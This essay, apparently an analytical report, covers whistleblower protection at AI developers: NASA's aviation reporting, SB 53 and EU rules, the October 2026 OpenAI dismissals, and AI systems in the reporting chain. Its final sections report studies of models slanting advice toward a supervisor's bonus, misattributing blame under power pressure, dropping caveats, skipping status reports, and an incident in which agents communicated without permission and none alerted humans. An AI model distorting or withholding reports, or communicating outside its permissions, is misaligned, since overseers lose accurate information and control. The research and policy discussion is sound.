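NASA has received more than two million reports. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better radar, cockpit warning systems and training all contributed, and nobody can observe how safe American aviation would have become without the scheme. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports can't show how common a hazard is. The evidence that pilots will report to a neutral body in exchange for limited immunity is therefore stronger than the evidence that their reports prevented a particular number of crashes.

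AI developers have had a problem much like United's and TWA's. Anthropic and Meta both ran tests with the same internet misconfiguration, and an engineer who found it at one company had no scheme like NASA's for alerting the other. But NASA's scheme protects pilots from the regulator, whereas an AI evaluator mostly fears her employer. Airlines have addressed that fear through separate agreements with the FAA and usually a union, under which they also limit how they discipline employees who report problems. An AI developer would have to make a similar promise voluntarily or be required to by law.

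### Warnings about things that are legal

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Even a 5% chance of losing $2 million has an expected cost of $100,000, four times the cost that silenced the evaluator in the example.

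That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation, and not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks if other routes had failed. The last request is the hardest for a developer to accept, because the details that prove a danger may also help a competitor or a hacker.

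Several laws now address part of the problem.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | In force since January 2026 |
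| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or managers | Introduced in May 2025; still pending in August 2026 |

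SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The law therefore creates an independent reporting line, and the monthly updates require the two-way contact that anonymous reporting ordinarily makes difficult.

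The quarterly minimum is slow for AI. A report that arrives at a random point in the quarter would wait about 46 days on average. At OpenAI, the first team saw the improvised message board about 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. The channel might not have helped even with a faster schedule, because people don't report things they regard as curiosities.

SB 53 covers some risks even when no law has been broken, but only very large ones. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An evaluator with six unusual log entries would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe there was a danger that large. She would have a stronger claim if the company had broken its own published safety framework or made a misleading public statement about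 catastrophic risk, because SB 53 prohibits both. A misleading internal summary does not by itself violate SB 53.

The EU directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It also protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. But it only covers reports of breaches of EU law. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The American federal bill would also protect reports of dangers that break no law, and its threshold for harm would be lower than California's 50 casualties.

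None of these laws provides for rewards to whistleblowers. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even if California adopted the SEC's top reward rate of 30%, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 per violation, much less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo risked.

### Practice after the 2024 letter

OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements in 2024 and later published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's October 2024 policy lets staff anonymously report breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerns that officer's conduct. The officer also helps decide on releases, so an employee who thinks a release decision was wrong has to judge whether it counts as misconduct that can go to the board.

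Disputes over individual departures have continued. Before the open letter, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said the company had reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about poor security and cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI denied that raising security concerns led to his departure. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she opposed a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

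In each case, the employer gave a reason unrelated to the warning, and outsiders couldn't check it. SB 53 makes such disputes easier to resolve in court for the employees it covers. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Many researchers have criticised their employers openly. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes this boldness to the shortage of top researchers, some of whom have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. But a famous scientist with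 other job offers has less to fear than a junior evaluator or a contractor, so these examples are weak evidence of how safe ordinary staff feel.

### The October 2026 dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called mishandling sensitive information. They wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and published the letter on 8 October.

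In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking material to The Information, a news outlet that had reported on new OpenAI models that might be harder to monitor. They also explained their conduct separately.

Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said he had followed OpenAI's existing policies while the company was still developing its rules for an unprecedented inquiry. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said he had consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing material and discussed the work with directors and executives. According to NPR, he said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

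Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If her account is complete, OpenAI punished her for a mistake she had reported herself, which aviation's limited immunity exists to prevent. The comparison would fail if she had opened other messages or used what she read.

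OpenAI rejected their interpretation, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's three recommendations: give outside auditors the access OpenAI had promised, keep frontier models monitorable, and support open discussion with outside researchers.

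Agreeing with the recommendations doesn't answer the complaint about the dismissals. The letter also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the type of information was crucial. He was right that the type matters, because passing on trade secrets would justify a very different response from passing on a warning about a weak monitor.

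SB 53 might protect some of what the three did. Balesni's conversations with directors and executives could qualify if they concerned a catastrophic danger. But telling METR about a danger is not a protected disclosure under the act, because METR is not a regulator. Employees who talk to outside evaluators therefore depend on company rules for protection, even though developers increasingly rely on those evaluators to check their claims.

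### What the two accounts imply

If OpenAI's account is right, employees who follow its information rules can still raise concerns safely. They would also benefit from knowing that colleagues can't leak what they report. But OpenAI hasn't described the violations, so a careful employee can't tell which conduct to avoid and may stop answering legitimate questions from METR. The dismissals could therefore reduce reporting even if every one was justified.

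If the three are right, employees will expect to risk their jobs by cooperating openly with evaluators. Some will keep quiet, and others will report in ways that hide their identity, such as leaking anonymously to a journalist. OpenAI would then be unable to ask them follow-up questions, and its executives might first learn of a problem from the news.

Both accounts could also be partly true, if the three broke rules that managers usually overlooked. To test this, an investigator would need the written rules, the dates they changed, and a record of what happened to other employees who had done the same things. Privacy may stop OpenAI from publishing such records, but the company could show them to the board's safety committee or an independent lawyer. On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent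 oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches, resigned from the company. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that those failures grow as AI systems become more capable.

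The safety employee who resigned from OpenAI praised his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but he thought the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He recommended the layers of backup and slow planning used at nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. TechCrunch covered the essay and reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

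In his published criticisms, Robinson objects to the pace of work but does not accuse anyone of suppressing a particular report. The criticisms therefore support the view that pressure to launch makes work less careful, but they provide little evidence about retaliation. If he is right, a better hotline would bring executives more warnings without giving anyone more time to act on them. His departure also did the kind of harm Hirschman described, because OpenAI lost the person who had overseen its launch safety reports, while his well-informed criticism reached readers of The Atlantic. Fortune (2024) had already reported Kokotajlo's view that resignations had decimated the company's staff working on the most severe risks.

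Long-serving AI employees can become rich before they leave, and some online commentators dismissed Robinson's essay for that reason. Wealth doesn't make his argument wrong, but it may help explain who speaks up, because it makes losing a job less costly, as higher unemployment benefits do. A developer that relies on its wealthiest staff to raise concerns will therefore hear less from newer employees, who may be the ones reading the logs.

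OpenAI's directors are in the best position to judge whether the dismissals discouraged employees from speaking up, because SB 53 entitles them to see internal reports every quarter. They could compare the months before and after October. If monitors kept finding as many incidents but employees reported far fewer, the employees had probably become more reluctant to report them.

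## What changes when AI systems do the reporting

AI systems now run tests, read logs and draft the summaries that managers see, which adds another layer between a finding and a decision. These systems could distort findings in ways of their own, even though they own no shares and can't lose their jobs, and so lack the most obvious human reasons to soften bad news. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that an AI system with its own goal, private information and some awareness of oversight would find it rational to withhold or distort information when monitoring is imperfect. Experiments in 2026 suggest that a model's reports can also change simply because it has been told it works for someone different.

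### Someone else's bonus

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models from eight laboratories to advise a fictional company on its spending. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast was $9.84 million, enough for the bonus. In the other half it was $9.77 million, and cutting either a $75,000 research programme or an $80,000 marketing campaign would secure the bonus but reduce later growth.

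The researchers changed two sentences in the model's instructions to make it accountable to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm, and named that same party as the recipient in the request. In every version, they told the model to be objective and to consider long-term value.

When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with an extra 3.5% for models reporting to the board and 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. Because a company might have good reasons to economise when income falls short, So and Imas attribute only the 3.8-point gap between the chief executive and the auditor to the reporting relationship. That gap is about $2,850 of the research budget.

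The evidence for this gap is weak. In a two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor together gives a gap of 4.2 points, and by the same test chance would produce one at least that large about 5.5% of the time.

The researchers included a placebo, a $75,000 equipment purchase that would not affect that year's operating income. Models showed no detectable tendency to cut it when the bonus was at risk, whoever they reported to. So they were not simply more cautious about all spending when the company was near its target.

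A follow-up with four models gives better evidence of favouritism. All four reported to the chief executive, but the bonus was either his or another executive's. The risk of missing the bonus increased the recommended cut by 12.2 points when it was his and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's. With an earnings target for the whole company in place of the bonus, the increase was 13.6 points, so the models served their supervisor's private interest about as readily as a company goal.

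Five of the eight models in the main study responded clearly to the chief executive's bonus: Grok 3 Mini, ERNIE 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen 3 80B. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the models to include some they expected to respond and some they didn't, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of AI models in general would respond. Most of the eight are also small or old by late 2026 standards.

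The researchers then tried adding a sentence to the instructions of models reporting to the chief executive.

| Added instruction | Extra cut when the bonus was at risk (percentage points, four models) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 |
| Imagine that an outside auditor will review the advice | 11.1 |
| Identify any conflicts of interest before advising | 7.3 |
| Consider all stakeholders | 10.3 |
| The bonus is a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice | 1.9 |

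Only the last instruction clearly worked, and whoever writes it must already know about the conflict. The researchers also ran the baseline and treated trials months apart, so changes to the models could explain part of the difference.

### From bonuses to safety reports

So and Imas say they did not test safety escalation. A research manager whose bonus depends on a launch date resembles the chief executive in their study, but a risk report differs from investment advice. A model can slant advice about funding a research programme because sensible people can disagree about it. It has less room to slant a count, such as six attempts in 200 runs, than a sentence about whether staff have fixed the problem. The result is a good reason to test the systems that draft risk reports, but it can't show how biased those systems are.

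The cause also differs from the one in Prendergast's yes-men model, where an analyst slants her answer because her pay depends on it. These AI models received no pay, so a developer can't correct them by changing a bonus scheme. But it can give the same logs to fresh copies of a model, tell some that they report to the research manager and others that they report to the board, and compare the summaries. This test, which would be impossible with an employee, resembles one that So and Imas recommend.

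Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied something closer to a safety report. AI reviewers in a simulated company investigated an incident with an internal cause, which a colleague wrongly blamed on an outside vendor. The reviewers blamed the vendor in their published conclusions in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20% when the colleague was a vice president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer of the available records when the colleague was the vice president.

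In a smaller experiment of 48 runs, power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while a senior title alone did not. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but the result suggests that an AI reviewer should not answer to the team it reviews. Four of the ten models never blamed the vendor. An independent check of the evidence before publication also helped. With that check, one model made no such error in 20 runs, which would have had only about a 1% chance of happening if the model were still making the error a fifth of the time.

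### What summaries leave out

A model can also leave out a warning without favouring anyone. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write reports on 120 British parliamentary inquiries. In each inquiry, the researchers added two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted scope, to one claim by each of two witnesses. When the models cited these claims, they dropped both limitations 47% of the time. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Reminding the models of their duty to the witnesses reduced the average to 33%.

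Those percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating how often real summaries fail, because three people who labelled a sample of the reports produced estimates of the loss ranging from 14% to 85%. Still, the evaluator's guess that longer tasks would bring out more interference is the kind of qualification that could be left out of a summary.

The models did much better with facts they could check. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues planted a false procedural fact in one side's arguments in a Supreme Court case and gave the models the correct record. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the error. But only 9% pointed it out under the basic instructions, and 25% did when the instructions spelled out a judge's duties. A similar summary of a safety dispute would usually not repeat the false claim, but it also usually wouldn't tell an executive that somebody had made it.

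Summaries can also change the tone. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries reduced the negativity, anger and fear in news articles. For 86.6% of the articles that used clickbait or sensationalism, the summaries had none. That is an improvement for most news readers, but in a company, the alarm in an engineer's message may be the only sign that she considers one item more urgent than the others.

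Status labels cause another kind of loss. In a second simulation by Ma and colleagues, AI agents passed news of a proposed discount through a chain of documents. In one run, a finance manager said he was inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved, but the email to the customer presented it as approved. Across 150 runs, a quarter of the final emails misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The mistake most often began in the status field of the customer database. A risk register that offers only "open" and "mitigated" could cause the same kind of error for a fix that staff have barely tested.

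Ordinary code can lose a warning before any model reads it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working system in which a summary function counted only checks marked "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the function left them out and reported that every rule held. In the same system, an alert passed through three steps that each removed some of the information about its cause, so the person who received it had nothing to act on.

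AI agents sometimes fail to report at all. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that agents gave a required final report 99.0% of the time, but gave a required status sentence at only 43.7% of the checkpoints during a task. Reminders helped little. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, recorded 573 failed checks in which an agent let a known deadline pass, including cases where it never sent an update it had promised. A developer that wants to hear about trouble during a long run would do better to have separate software collect the status than to ask the agent for it.

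### AI systems that check other AI systems

None of the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated without permission in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human, and METR found only a handful that considered doing so. Developers therefore need other systems to watch the agents and examine what they did.

A second AI system doesn't necessarily provide an independent check on the first. Xie and colleagues also simulated decisions on scientific papers, in which one agent made a recommendation and another, with access to the same paper and reviews, made the final decision. In each of the 944 cases, most of the reviews were vague and contradicted the paper's real outcome. The agents followed those reviews 48% of the time, and the second agent almost never corrected the first, agreeing with it in 933 cases.

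How well a checker finds a fault depends heavily on what it reads. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, asked AI auditors to find where a fault had entered a chain of agents. When none of the agents' reports named the true source, auditors who read those reports found it 4.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Auditors who read the raw records of the same episodes found it 60.3% of the time. Deleting only the agents' conclusions from the reports raised the success rate from 4.1% to 45.2%. Where the agents had been right, the same deletion lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7%. An auditor who reaches a view from the raw records before reading the agents' conclusions could avoid some of the harm from wrong conclusions and keep some of the benefit of correct ones.

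METR's investigators had the raw records but too many to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One AI assistant missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and one account didn't make clear that an agent's conduct had been deceptive.

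GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The investigators did not have that time and considered an investigation of this scale infeasible without AI.

Spot checks can show whether an AI assistant's analysis of transcripts is sloppy. If the assistant misreads 5% of them, a person who rereads 30 at random has about a 79% chance of finding at least one mistake. But she still won't know which of the other transcripts it misread, so she should read the evidence herself for any claim that could change a decision.

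### Alerts that bypass managers

The strongest argument for automation is speed. In the plan it published after the incident, OpenAI connects AI monitors directly to security and research staff and aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the company's 30-minute rule on pausing then applies. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop a test if nobody answered the page.

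In the invented case, an alert like this would bypass the team lead who cut the finding to one line and the research manager who called it mitigated. The evaluator would not have to decide whether to speak up, and responders would see the activity before anybody had summarised it. The responders could act within about an hour, whereas nearly eight weeks passed between when the first team saw the message board and when OpenAI decided to stop the runs.

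The alert goes to responders, though, and someone still has to decide what to tell the chief executive and the board. That person may ask an AI system to write the summary. People also choose which activity to monitor, how severe an alert is, what counts as proof that it is false, and when to restart. On 27 June, an accurate automatic alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff, and they let the run continue.

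Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning staying readable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published by the Australian government's industry department, warns that losing this readability would undermine human oversight. The department calls protecting it a collective action problem because many companies would have to take care at once.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose monitors review 100,000 runs a day, ten of which are dangerous. They catch nine of the ten but also flag one harmless run in a thousand. Staff then receive about 109 alerts a day, which take about 55 hours to review at half an hour each. A higher alert threshold might cut the false alarms to ten but catch only six of the dangerous runs.

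A research manager who has lost several days to false alarms has a reasonable argument for a stricter alert threshold. If she also has a launch date to meet, the pressure that might once have softened her reports could now affect the threshold, and therefore which alerts staff see. An auditor would find that easier to detect than a softened sentence, provided the company logs every change to the threshold, with the date, the reason and who approved it.
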